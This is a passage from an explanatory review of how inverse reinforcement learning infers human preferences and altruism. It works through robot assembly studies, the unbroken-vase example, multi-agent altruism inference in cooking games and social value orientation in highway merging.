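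They asked 18 people to place screws in three positions while a robot drilled each one. During training the person and the robot swapped jobs, so that the person could demonstrate how they wanted the robot to drill. An algorithm then sorted the 54 recorded sequences into groups. Each group z has a table θ giving the probability of each action after the one before it, and the probability of a whole sequence in that group is a product:

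P(x₁, x₂, x₃, … | z) = θ(x₂ | x₁) × θ(x₃ | x₂) × …

The algorithm starts with random tables and puts each sequence in the group whose table makes it most probable. It then recalculates each table by counting the actions in its group, and repeats both steps until no sequence changes groups. For each group, the researchers ran Abbeel and Ng's IRL algorithm, which looks for feature weights that produce a policy matching the group's average feature counts. The robot treats a new partner's type as a hidden part of the state and updates the probability of each type as the partner works.

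Suppose that "batch" cooks in the kitchen immediately pass 10 per cent of the onions they chop, and "one-by-one" cooks immediately pass 80 per cent. A robot that considers the two types equally likely at first will assign a probability of 89 per cent to the one-by-one type after one immediate pass, and 98 per cent after two. But it has no type for a cook who immediately passes half the onions. After ten immediate passes and ten delays from such a cook, it would assign a probability of 99.7 per cent to the one-by-one type.

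The algorithm sorted people in the screw task into two groups, and its sorting agreed with a human expert's 96.5 per cent of the time. The expert called people "safe" if they wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" if they wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was placed. The evidence doesn't establish the motives these names imply, because someone who places all the screws first may be wary of the drill or may just dislike interruptions.

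Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested the procedure in a larger experiment in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*. An industrial robot held a box while a person pretended to refinish one side with a brush. Fifteen people first gave demonstrations by telling the robot how to move the box. Another 36 then worked with the robot in three conditions: they commanded it by voice, it followed rewards an expert had written by hand, or it followed rewards learned from the demonstrations. The analysis covers 30 of the 36, because two left part of a questionnaire blank and the researchers dropped four more at random to keep the groups equal.

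Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned rewards than when they commanded it. This is weak evidence, since a robot that waits for commands can't anticipate anything. They also found the robot more responsive with the learned rewards than with the expert's, which is stronger evidence. The task took 102.8 seconds on average with the learned rewards, 111.4 with the expert's and 107.4 with voice commands, but these differences were not statistically significant. The learned rewards saved time in two of the four places where participants stood, and added time in one where a few simple commands were enough.

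Those standing places make it doubtful that the robot had learned personal preferences. The researchers chose four places, every participant worked from all of them, and each required a different box position. The algorithm also found four types, which differed in whether the box moved left or right and whether it tilted and moved down. A participant who walked round to the other side would have changed type, so although the robot was responding to something useful, much of it was where the person stood.

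### Taking a preference to a new task

It is better evidence of a preference if the same pattern turns up in a different task. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, had 19 graduate students do a six-step assembly task, which took about four minutes, and build a model aeroplane in 17 steps, which took about nine. To compare the two, they used six features that apply to both. Two record whether the person keeps using the same part or the same tool. The other four measure how early or late the person does the steps that take physical or mental effort. If ψ is the fraction of the task already completed and ε is the person's own rating of a step's effort, then

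late effort = ψ × ε  and  early effort = (1 − ψ) × ε

A step with a rating of 5 adds 4.5 to late effort if it comes 90 per cent of the way through, and 0.5 if it comes 10 per cent of the way through. Someone with a high weight on late effort leaves the hard steps until last. The researchers used maximum-entropy IRL to estimate each person's weights from the short task, then used those weights to predict each next step of the aeroplane task.

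The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, against 54.3 per cent for picking at random among the available steps. But the same six features with random weights were right 82.8 per cent of the time, so a person's own weights added less than four percentage points. Much of the accuracy came from the features and from constraints on the order, such as having to insert a bolt before screwing it in. The first step is a fairer test, because everyone had three options and no earlier step had narrowed them down. The weights predicted it correctly for 11 of the 19 people, against about six expected by chance. So something does seem to carry over, though random weights are a weak comparison. Predicting each person's steps with another participant's weights would show whether the robot needs to learn that person's preferences or only those that people generally share.

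In a follow-up with a robot that fetched parts, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, let the robot revise the weights whenever it predicted wrongly. With 18 participants, they compared three versions:

| Starting weights for the aeroplane | Revised during the task? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
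| From the short task | Yes | 81.8% |
| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| From the short task | No | 76.9% |

Updating the weights during the job helped more than carrying them over from the short task. The practical gain was small. Participants waited about 174 seconds for the robot when it anticipated them, compared with 184 when it moved only on request, and the total time hardly changed. Still, 14 of the 18 participants preferred the robot that anticipated them.

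A missing feature reduced accuracy more. In another experiment with ten new people, Nemlekar and colleagues removed "keeps the same part" from the robot's list of features. Accuracy was 71 per cent, and it rose to 84 per cent when the robot could ask people which feature it had missed.

A robot doesn't always need the right weights to help with a new task. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a traveller who puts a weight of 0.8 on saving time and 0.2 on saving money. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.9, who cares more about money than time, would take the same path as the traveller on both a short practice map and the longer map where the robot has to predict the route. A robot that inferred those weights from the practice map would have the traveller's priorities wrong but could still guide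 them across the longer map. The error would matter on a map where the quick route was expensive.

People also express preferences by stopping a robot and correcting it. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people. They assume that a person values the corrected movement more than what the robot was about to do. They also assume that the robot's behaviour was getting worse in the person's eyes just before the person stepped in, perhaps after a good start. Each assumption gives pairs of a better and a worse behaviour, from which an algorithm fits a value function V:

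P(a preferred to b) = Θ( (V(a) − V(b)) / σ )

Here Θ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and σ is the amount of noise. Comparisons from after the intervention worked especially well for inferring the person's goal, and those from before it worked well for forecasting corrections. Combining the two worked well for both, even for people whose corrections the algorithm had never seen.

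This success with strangers is useful, but it suggests that V captures judgements people share. To show that V captures personal taste, a study would have to find that a person's earlier corrections predict their later ones better than a stranger's corrections do. Wang and Fitzgerald also point out that goal inference and forecasting are only indirect measures of a person's true values, which nobody can observe.

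Changes in the surroundings can expose a preference that the robot has learned wrongly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a study in which 12 people corrected a robot in words as its environment changed. A correction could fix the behaviour immediately, but the next change could reveal another misunderstanding. The study's system, FLEX, learned afterwards from these corrections and from expert demonstrations. By the end of the sequence it had learned the user's reward, while rival methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. This is an early result from only 12 people, but it fits the assembly studies, where the list of features mattered more than the exact weights.

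### What an unbroken vase shows

An observer can sometimes infer a person's preference without seeing them act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

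The robot sees only the present state of the room, s₀. For each candidate set of reward weights w, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past ending in s₀ | w)

The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the room's current state most likely. It starts from a guess, simulates what Alice might have done earlier, gives more importance to the more likely pasts, and adjusts the weights to make those pasts even more likely.

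Suppose Alice can take two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and if she does, she always takes the clear one. If the robot starts from even odds that she cares, finding the vase intact after one trip raises the probability to 67 per cent, and finding it intact after ten trips raises it to 99.9 per cent. But if the vase stands in a corner that neither route crosses, it will survive whether she cares or not, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact.

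Shah and colleagues found the same weakness in small simulated rooms. Their robot avoided a vase that had been in Alice's way, but broke one that was in its own way and far from her route. It did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because it then considered routes on which she would have hit the vase.

In another room, the robot saw two apples in a basket and began picking more, as Alice wanted. But it also inferred preferences she didn't have. In the vase room, it inferred that she slightly liked carpets, because the way to her door usually crossed them. In a third room, where she had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, it inferred that she wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries. The robot still behaved correctly in both the vase room and the train room.

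The method also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been in the room. If it assumes 100 steps when she has taken far fewer, it treats two apples as a sign that she isn't interested in apples, although the evidence about what she avoids breaking remains reliable. The robot must also know how the room works to distinguish what people caused from what would have happened anyway. The method misses preferences that the world satisfies without anyone's effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there.

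Alice was a simulation with a single reward function, but many people use a real kitchen. A glass jug on the counter may be intact because this cook is careful, because the owner shouts at people who break things, or because someone replaced it yesterday. Later work has made the method less dependent on toy rooms, but not on these assumptions about the past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used learned models to simulate the past and reproduced physical skills in simulation from a single state. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) uses a language model to predict where someone would put the remaining objects in a partly arranged room, and 108 online raters ranked the results. The room's layout and the uses of its surfaces still led to errors about people's preferences, according to the paper.

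### Habit, skill, fatigue and layout

A cook may chop every onion before passing any because they enjoy working that way, trained in a kitchen that did it that way, are clumsy at switching between jobs, are tired, or have a chopping board too far from the stove. Some researchers would count several of these reasons as part of the preference. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes people's preferences for arranging household objects with four constructs, including habitual convenience and spatial practicality. The difference hardly matters for a robot putting away the plates tonight, but it matters when the kitchen changes. If the board is moved closer to the stove, a cook who was only avoiding a long walk will want to work differently.

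Layout is the easiest of these to test. The same cook can work in a mirror-image kitchen, or one with the board next to the stove. If the order of work changes with the furniture, the layout explains it. The 2015 box experiment already had part of this design, since every participant worked from all four places. An analysis could subtract the behaviour participants shared in each place and check whether individual differences remained. Shah and colleagues applied a similar control on a small scale when they let Alice's starting point vary, and her apparent liking for carpets disappeared.

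The influence of skill is harder to remove. In the box experiment, people who took longer to complete the task by voice command tended to like commanding the robot less (a correlation of −0.58). Their slowness may have caused the dislike, or the reverse. To find out, a researcher could train people until they were equally fast with both methods and then let them choose. The assembly studies have a related problem, because the researchers asked participants to plan the fastest sequence. Someone who keeps hold of the screwdriver may do so because they think swapping tools wastes time, not because they like using one tool at a time. Researchers could remove that reason by making every sequence take the same total time and telling participants so.

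Some people in the assembly work said they left the heavy steps until late to avoid tiring themselves early. If fatigue is the whole reason, regular rests should weaken the pattern, and a cook's order of work should differ between the start and the end of a shift. Beliefs can also be mistaken for preferences. One aeroplane builder left a propeller part until last, apparently because they were afraid of breaking the propellers during the other steps. If the propellers had been unbreakable, this person might have fitted them first.

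To separate habit from preference, a researcher could set out the ingredients for chopping first on some evenings and for passing one by one on others, until the cook was used to both. The cook would then choose the arrangement for the following week. A cook who had only been following a habit should have no strong preference, but one who still asks for chopping first, even if it means a short wait, prefers it. This test won't always separate the two, because people can come to like what they are used to.

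All these controls make the rival explanations predict different actions. One practice task in the 2024 assembly study didn't do this. Every pair of steps that used the same tool also used the same part, so the robot couldn't learn which of the two a person wanted to keep. A better task included steps that used the same tool but different parts. Among 19 people, accuracy on the aeroplane was 81 per cent after the better task and 75 per cent after the first.

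Some working preferences also depend on the partner. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, tried to learn how much of a tidying job a person wants to do. Their method helped with some simulated partners but not all, and their only results with people come from a pilot study. A person who leaves most of the tidying to the robot may be tired or unskilled, or may be willing to work but see no reason to spare a machine the effort.

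## Can it tell concern for others from self-interest?

Someone who does part of the tidying to spare a colleague is acting on the colleague's wishes as well as their own. To detect this, an observer has to estimate what both people want and how much the helper cares about what the colleague wants, often from the same few actions.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the problem with one formula. When several people work together, person i acts to maximise

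Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other people's r)

Here rᵢ is the person's intrinsic reward, meaning everything they want for themselves, and λᵢ is their altruism level. Someone with λ = 0 ignores other people's rewards, while someone with λ = 1 weighs them equally with their own. Someone with λ = −1 wants others to lose as much as they want to gain. The idea comes from an altruism scale that Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966. If two cooks both have λ = 1, they have the same reward function and work as a perfect team. If both have λ = −1, one cook's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. The formula also covers intermediate values, such as a cook who mostly wants to finish their own soup but would rather their colleague's didn't burn.

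### Why one colleague is not enough

Take the cook who passes the onion 20 times in 100, and call the colleague Ben. With β = 1, the gap in value between passing and keeping is −1.39. Under the altruism model this gap has two parts:

gap = t + λb

where t is what the cook personally gains or loses by passing, and b is what the onion is worth to Ben. Suppose b is 2. The observer then has one equation with two unknowns, and very different cooks satisfy it. The table shows four of them, along with what each would do if Chloe took Ben's place. Chloe works further from the onion crate, so an onion is worth 4 to her.

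| Altruism level λ | Cook's own reward for passing, t | Passes to Ben in 100 chances | Passes to Chloe in 100 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.61 | 20 | 3 |
| 0 | −1.39 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | −2.39 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | −3.39 | 20 | 65 |

All four cooks treat Ben the same way. The cook with λ = −1 enjoys handing onions over but resents Ben having them, and the cook with λ = 1 hates handing them over but does it for Ben's sake. An observer could not tell the cooks apart however long they worked with Ben, but could once Chloe arrives, because each cook's own taste for passing stays the same while the benefit to the colleague doubles.

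This only works if the observer has the benefits right, because a mistake about what Chloe wants leads to a mistake about how kind the cook is. Suppose the cook passes to Chloe 40 times in 100, and the observer thinks an onion is worth 3 to her when it is actually worth 4. The observer will then infer an altruism level of about 1 when the true level is 0.5.

The cook might also have favourites. A cook whose dislike of passing is 1.39, who cares nothing for Ben and who has an altruism level of 0.25 towards Chloe would also make 20 passes to Ben and 40 to Chloe. Villin and Dimitrakakis exclude this possibility by assuming that a person's altruism level is the same towards every partner. They say the assumption keeps the setting simple and could be relaxed, but their proof relies on it.

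### What the theorem requires

In practice, the observer has to learn what an onion is worth to Ben from Ben's own behaviour, which may also mix self-interest with concern for the cook. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore infer everyone's intrinsic rewards and altruism levels together. Suppose that people work in groups of n, drawn from a pool of n + 1, and that the observer sees each person in at least two different groups. For a two-person kitchen, three cooks and three pairings are enough. If each cook's partners behave differently enough from each other, the observer can determine every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant.

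A change of colleague helps for the same reason as a change of kitchen. What happens after the cook passes an onion depends on what the colleague does with it, so from the cook's side the colleague is part of the environment. "Differently enough" therefore means almost the same here as in the theorem by Cao and colleagues about two kitchens. For each action a, Tₐ is the table of transition probabilities when the cook takes action a and the colleague behaves as usual. The matrices I − γTₐ for all the actions form one stack, with those for Ben on the left and those for Chloe on the right, so the stack has two columns for every state. If its rank, the number of independent columns, is one less than the total number of columns, the reward is determined up to an added constant.

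Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) give the full proof in an earlier version of the paper. Suppose the observer's estimate of the cook's λ is too high. The predictions would stay right only if another error cancelled this one. An error about the rewards the cook expects later can't do so, because the rank condition allows only constant errors there. Nor can an error about the cook's own tastes, because it would have to cancel one amount with Ben and a different amount with Chloe. Underestimating how much the colleagues want things could offset the effect of a larger λ on the cook, but the predictions for the colleagues' own behaviour would then be wrong.

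The proof rules out these errors one at a time, but it leaves out the reasoning for its conclusion that no combination of them would work either. It also relies on an unstated assumption that the colleagues' rewards vary from state to state. If Ben and Chloe don't care what happens in the kitchen, the cook's λ multiplies a constant and doesn't affect what the cook does.

The other conditions are strict. The observer has to know β and each person's exact policy in each group. Everyone must be in a quantal response equilibrium, meaning that each person is Boltzmann-rational given how the others actually behave. The cooks must also already know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this last assumption reasonable for people who know each other well, and note that without it people's behaviour would change as they learned about their partners. They admit that the rank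 condition is hard to check in practice. They take the theorem as a reason to collect recordings from several groups, and estimate the rewards with a Bayesian method instead of solving the equations.

### From recordings to an estimate

Their main method has two steps. For each group separately, it works out how each person behaves. It starts from the assumption that all actions are equally likely, updates this with the recording, and draws a sample of plausible policies. It then considers candidate explanations, each consisting of an intrinsic reward and an altruism level for every person, the same in all groups. For each sampled policy, it calculates what a Boltzmann-rational person with the candidate's rewards would do, given how the colleagues behave. The candidate loses plausibility according to how far this prediction is from the policy:

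P(candidate | policies) ∝ P(candidate) × exp(−cΔ)

Here c controls how strictly people are assumed to act on their rewards. For each person in a group, the method sums over all states the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the candidate predicts. The distance Δ is the largest of these sums. The method averages over possible values of β and multiplies the results from all the groups.

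Suppose the cook passes to Ben 20 times in 100 and to Chloe 40 times. The candidate with λ = 0 fits the recording with Ben perfectly, so its distance there is 0. With Chloe it predicts 20 passes, and the divergence is

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) = 0.10

If c is 50, this one state makes the self-interested candidate nearly 190 times less plausible than the candidate with λ = 0.5, which fits both recordings. If the observer had only the recording with Ben, the two candidates would fit equally well.

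Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on three-player games with random rules and 512 states. They drew the players from a pool of four, which gives four possible groups. Each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either from one group or split evenly across all four. They scaled the errors so that random guessing scores 1. The table compares the two-step method with a more direct one, which computes the equilibrium for each candidate and checks it against the recorded actions.

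| Error in the altruism level | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |

If the true levels and the random guesses are both spread evenly from −5 to 5, the range the experiments allowed, then 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, and 0.352 to about 2.4. Two existing methods for learning rewards from groups scored 0.855 and 3.313 using only one group.

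Extra groups clearly help the two-step method. But the direct method did quite well with only one group, which Villin and Dimitrakakis call surprising. The programmed players followed exactly the equilibrium that the direct method assumes, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people. Both methods also start with assumptions about which rewards are likely, and these can determine the answer when the recording doesn't. The direct method was less reliable in games with four players, and it took about 6,200 seconds on the random games, compared with 384 for the two-step method.

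The prior matters with several groups too. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards almost flat, their estimates of intrinsic reward became no better than guessing. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to such settings than estimates of intrinsic reward. Inference was also difficult when players acted almost at random or almost perfectly, which fits the earlier finding that occasional mistakes are informative.

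They then tried a cooking game with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef gets a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. The game has 3,420 states, and the chefs can pass ingredients or block each other's way to the pot. All three were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels drawn from between −0.25 and 0. The error in the estimated altruism levels was 0.008 when 1,000 trajectories were split across the three possible pairs, and 0.076 when all 1,000 came from one pair.

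The figure of 0.008 is low partly because it compares the method with random guessing, which is easy to beat when every true level is close to 0. If the random guesses are spread from −5 to 5, the figure corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, as wide as the whole range of the chefs' true levels. So the method could probably tell that the chefs were neither devoted to each other nor seriously hostile, but not which of them was indifferent and which was mildly hostile.

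The estimates of the intrinsic rewards improved more, with the error falling from 0.225 with one pair to 0.016 with three. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards, and varied its altruism level. With the rewards inferred from three pairs, a higher level reliably made the remaining chef better off. With the rewards from one of the existing methods, a higher level didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the AI was giving more weight to wishes it had inferred wrongly.

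All the players in these experiments were simulations, programmed to know each other's rewards and to keep the same altruism level with everyone. The results show that the method can recover altruism from agents that fit the model, but not that people fit it.

### When colleagues are still getting to know each other

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop the assumption that teammates know each other's rewards, which is false for new colleagues. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for working out what other people think and want. In their model, each person starts with a few rough guesses about what a teammate might want and updates the probability of each guess as the teammate acts. The algorithm reconstructs these changing beliefs from the recorded behaviour. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL on each person separately,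 simulating the teammate according to that person's beliefs at each moment.

The test used a simulated rescue team. A medic could search for victims, treat them and call for help, while an explorer could search and respond to calls. Both had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. The explorer's true reward weighted evacuating victims at 0.50, searching at 0.25 and being near a teammate who had called for help at 0.25. The recordings covered 16 runs of 25 steps each.

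The inferred weight on responding to calls depended heavily on the guesses that Wu and colleagues supplied:

| What the algorithm assumed the explorer thought about the medic | Inferred weight on responding to calls (true weight 0.25) |
|---|---|
| The explorer knew the medic's true reward | 0.01 |
| The medic had the true reward, the opposite reward or no goals | 0.62 |
| The medic cared only about the task, cared only about helping or had no goals | 0.26 |

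Depending on the condition, the explorer in the same recordings appears to be almost indifferent to calls for help, to care about them more than anything else, or to care about them exactly as much as it actually does. Yet agents using any of these rewards behaved much like the original explorer. This is likely because every evacuation required both the explorer and the medic, so an explorer who cared only about evacuations would also have had reason to go when called. The estimate of 0.26 may be due to chance, since Wu and colleagues did not check whether the differences between these conditions were statistically significant.

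The weights never settled when the researchers told the algorithm that each agent believed its teammate had the opposite of its real goals. They conclude that the choice of starting guesses is "paramount". Their method also reproduced the behaviour of simulated teammates that were actually learning about each other, but they have not yet tried it on people.

### Sharing onions with a stranger

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in by watching, as a child does. They chose altruism as a test case and recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist, so they expected the Latino participants to share more.

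The participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. Each needs three onions to make a soup and scores 10 points for every soup delivered. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, and the chef on the right has to walk much farther between them. The chef on the left can help by putting onions on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this leaves less time to make their own soups.

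Each participant played three 60-second rounds, on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. The other chef was always a computer program, though participants weren't told this. In rounds 1 and 3, the program called for help with an exclamation mark whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, it shared onions with a randomly chosen half of the participants and never shared with the rest.

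In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (roughly one for every four soups), and White participants shared 0.14 (roughly one for every seven). The difference was statistically significant only in round 1.

Oliveira and colleagues then applied IRL to round 1. They cut the recordings into 2,958 traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. The onion went to the bridge in 476 of these traces, or 16 per cent. The researchers described each state of the game with 18 numbers. These gave the player's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove; the direction the player faced; progress along the shortest path to the stove; and whether an onion was in the player's hands, in the pot, on the bridge or in the other chef's hands.

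They used a version of maximum-entropy IRL in which a small neural network, instead of a weighted sum, turns the 18 numbers into a reward. Training adjusts the network until a policy that maximises this reward visits each state about as often as the participants did. They trained one network for each group and two more for comparison, one using only the traces that ended in sharing and the other using only those that didn't.

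Onions in the player's own pot had a high value in both groups' reward functions. If that value is set to 1, an onion in the other chef's possession was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's. Oliveira and colleagues applied the reward functions, without further training, to six new kitchen layouts where sharing took more or less walking than before. In every layout, sharing was worth more relative to cooking under the Latino group's reward function than under the White group's.

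Another experiment used a money-sharing task instead of a kitchen task. An AI agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units to expenses at every step. Every so often, the AI agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other agent receives only 2. At each step, the AI agent can keep its money or donate one unit. Its reward is 1 while it has money, plus a weight of 0.27 or 0.08 while the other agent has money, with a penalty for running out. The AI agent donated more often with the weight of 0.27 than with 0.08.

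### What the two weights measure

The donation result is much weaker than it looks. The researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" would become "other agent has the resource", and that "onions in pot" would become "I have the resource". After this translation, the two agents differed in only one number. An agent that gets more reward when someone else has money has more reason to give money away, wherever the number came from. No people played the donation task, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have donated more than the White ones. Oliveira and colleagues say this comparison should be made and that a mismatch would mean the AI was "culturally misaligned". They also cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local tradition of gift-giving. If describing a game differently can change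 how generously people play it, a weight learned in the onion task may not apply to a task about money.

It is also unclear whether culture explains the difference between 0.27 and 0.08. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino group and 22 per cent of the White group, and men shared more. According to the paper's appendix, the effect of gender was twice as large as the effect of cultural group. The Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But the researchers trained the reward functions without these controls, so the two weights include the effect of gender. They also fitted only one reward function to each group, which gives no estimate of the margin of error for either weight.

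Participants also had little to lose by sharing, because they got the same pay however many soups they delivered and gave up only points in a one-minute game. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that paying participants per soup might change it.

Even if both weights are accurate, they may not measure concern. In round 1 every participant faced the same program in the same kitchen, like the cook who only ever works with Ben. A participant may have put onions on the bridge because they wanted the other chef to do well, or because they enjoyed using the bridge, felt that a call for help requires an answer, or wanted the exclamation mark to go away. Any of these motives would raise the weight on the other chef having an onion. An experimenter could follow Villin and Dimitrakakis and vary how much an onion helps, for instance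 by moving the other chef's supply closer in some rounds. People who care about the other chef's soup should share less in those rounds, while people who like using the bridge should share as much as before. Oliveira and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought or intended, which they list as a limitation.

The weights also describe group averages, so they are less useful for understanding a particular collaborator. Individuals within each group varied more than the groups did, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 onions per soup against a difference of 0.10 between the averages. Koev (2026) warns in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis on simulated driving, that when IRL fits one reward function to people with different styles, it tends to produce an arbitrary average that misrepresents them. Koev avoids this by having the designer choose how considerate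 the system should be, so the method does not detect how considerate people are.

Fitting a separate weight for each participant would need far more data. Each participant handled about ten onions on average in round 1. If someone shared two out of ten, a 95 per cent interval for their underlying rate of sharing would run from about 6 to 51 per cent, so they might rarely share or might share about half the time.

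### Does IRL add anything to counting onions?

Counting the shared onions is enough to show which group shared more. The learned weights rank the groups in the same order but exaggerate the difference. The White participants shared more than half as many onions per soup as the Latino participants, but their learned weight on the other chef having an onion is less than a third as large.

Oliveira and colleagues reply that an agent trained to copy each group would only reproduce its average behaviour. IRL attaches values to features of the situation, so the same values can guide an agent in new situations that share those features. They add that these values are easier for people to inspect than a large neural network trained to copy behaviour.

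The usual argument for inferring rewards is that they help predict behaviour in new situations, and it applies here. A count of one onion for every four soups can't be used to predict what will happen when someone moves the bridge. In the new layouts, both groups' reward functions gave sharing a relatively high value when it took fewer steps than cooking. This is a prediction about people, and it could be wrong.

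But the experiment doesn't test this. People played only the original layout, and in the new ones the researchers compared one trained agent with another. A fair test would have new participants play all seven layouts. It would compare the reward function's predictions with those of a simple rule, such as "people share at the same rate everywhere" or "people share more when it is quicker". If the reward function did no better, we could learn as much by counting onions.

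### Returning a favour

The other chef's behaviour had the strongest effect in the experiment. Participants who received onings in round 2 shared about twice as many per soup in round 3 as they had in round 1, while those who received none shared about as much as before. Both groups had played on the difficult side of the kitchen, so learning how hard the other chef's job was does not seem to have been enough to change people's behaviour.

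This is awkward for the idea that IRL had found a stable value. A reward function learned from round 1 has the same weight on the other chef's onion in round 3, whatever happened in between. To allow for reciprocity, we can let the altruism level depend on how the colleague has behaved:

λ = λ₀ + ρh

Here h is 1 if the colleague has recently helped and 0 otherwise, λ₀ is the cook's unconditional concern, and ρ is how strongly the cook responds to being helped. In one example, the cook's own reward for passing an onion is −2.39 and the onion is worth 2 to the colleague. If the colleague always helps, a cook with only unconditional concern (λ₀ = 0.5, ρ = 0) and a cook who only returns favours (λ₀ = 0, ρ = 0.5) both pass 20 times in 100. If the colleague stops helping, the first still passes 20 times in 100, but the second passes only 8 times.

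A long recording of two colleagues who always help each other is poor evidence of how either would treat someone who didn't. Reciprocity can also mislead an observer who changes the cook's partner to measure λ. If Chloe happens to be more helpful than Ben, a cook who only returns favours will give her more onions, and the observer may conclude that the cook cares how much Chloe needs them. Villin and Dimitrakakis list altruism that depends on past actions as a direction for future work.

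The round 3 result doesn't prove that participants were returning a favour either. Being helped might have put them in a better mood, or convinced them that people normally shared in the game. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell some participants that a new player had joined for round 3. Someone returning a favour would have less reason to help the newcomer, while someone who had learned that players share would help them just as much.

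### Concern on the road

Drivers' apparent concern for each other can change even faster. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, wanted self-driving cars to predict whether a human driver would make room for them. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the balance between one's own reward and another person's as an angle φ:

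utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

At 0° a driver is purely self-interested, and at 45° both rewards count equally. At 90° only the other driver's reward counts, and at −45° the driver wants a higher reward than the other driver. For angles φ between −90° and 90°, the altruism level λ is the tangent of φ, so this is essentially the same formula as Villin and Dimitrakakis's.

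Schwarting and colleagues used IRL to learn what drivers generally want, such as progress, comfort and distance from other cars. For each driver they then predicted the paths that would follow from different angles, and gave most weight to the angles whose paths came closest to the one the driver took. They tested this on 92 merges from recordings of a Los Angeles highway, US 101, and measured how far each model's predictions were from the drivers' actual positions:

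| Model of the drivers | Prediction error, relative to the simplest model |
|---|---|
| Other cars are moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other but are purely self-interested | 0.947 |
| Each driver has the single angle that fits the encounter best | 0.821 |
| The angle can change during the encounter | 0.753 |

Allowing for concern therefore improved predictions much more than allowing for interaction alone. Some improvement was likely anyway, because a model with an adjustable angle for each driver can fit more patterns of driving. But the gain is large enough to suggest that the angle captures something real about how people drive.

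The concern for others that the model infers may not be a lasting trait of the driver. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, a driver in the main lane looked self-interested two seconds in and left no room for the merging car. Three seconds later the driver dropped back and looked much more considerate, then closed the gap once the other car was in and looked self-interested again. People's values don't change that quickly, so the driver may not have noticed the other car at first, or may have decided that letting it in was better than a collision. In the model, either would appear as a change in concern for the other driver.

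The estimates also depend on whether the drivers affect each other. In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate while the cars were far apart, became accurate when they had to negotiate, and drifted away from 80° afterwards. Similarly, the vase in the corner was uninformative because nobody walked past it.

Later studies estimate the same angle directly with maximum-entropy IRL. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) re-estimates it over a moving window of recent driving, so the estimate can follow changes in the angle. *SocialTraj* (2025) recovers it from a car's observed path to predict where the car will go next. Predictions of the next few seconds can be about as accurate whether the angle reflects concern for others, caution or the shape of the road.

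Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers looked significantly more competitive than the others. But someone whose lane is about to end has to push in, however considerate they are. To find out how much of the difference comes from the drivers themselves, researchers would have to follow the same people through both roles and see whether those who made room for others also merged more gently. They could also give the drivers psychologists' questionnaire for social value orientation and check whether the answers agree with the angles inferred from their driving.

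## Can it show which moral values a person holds and how much each weighs?

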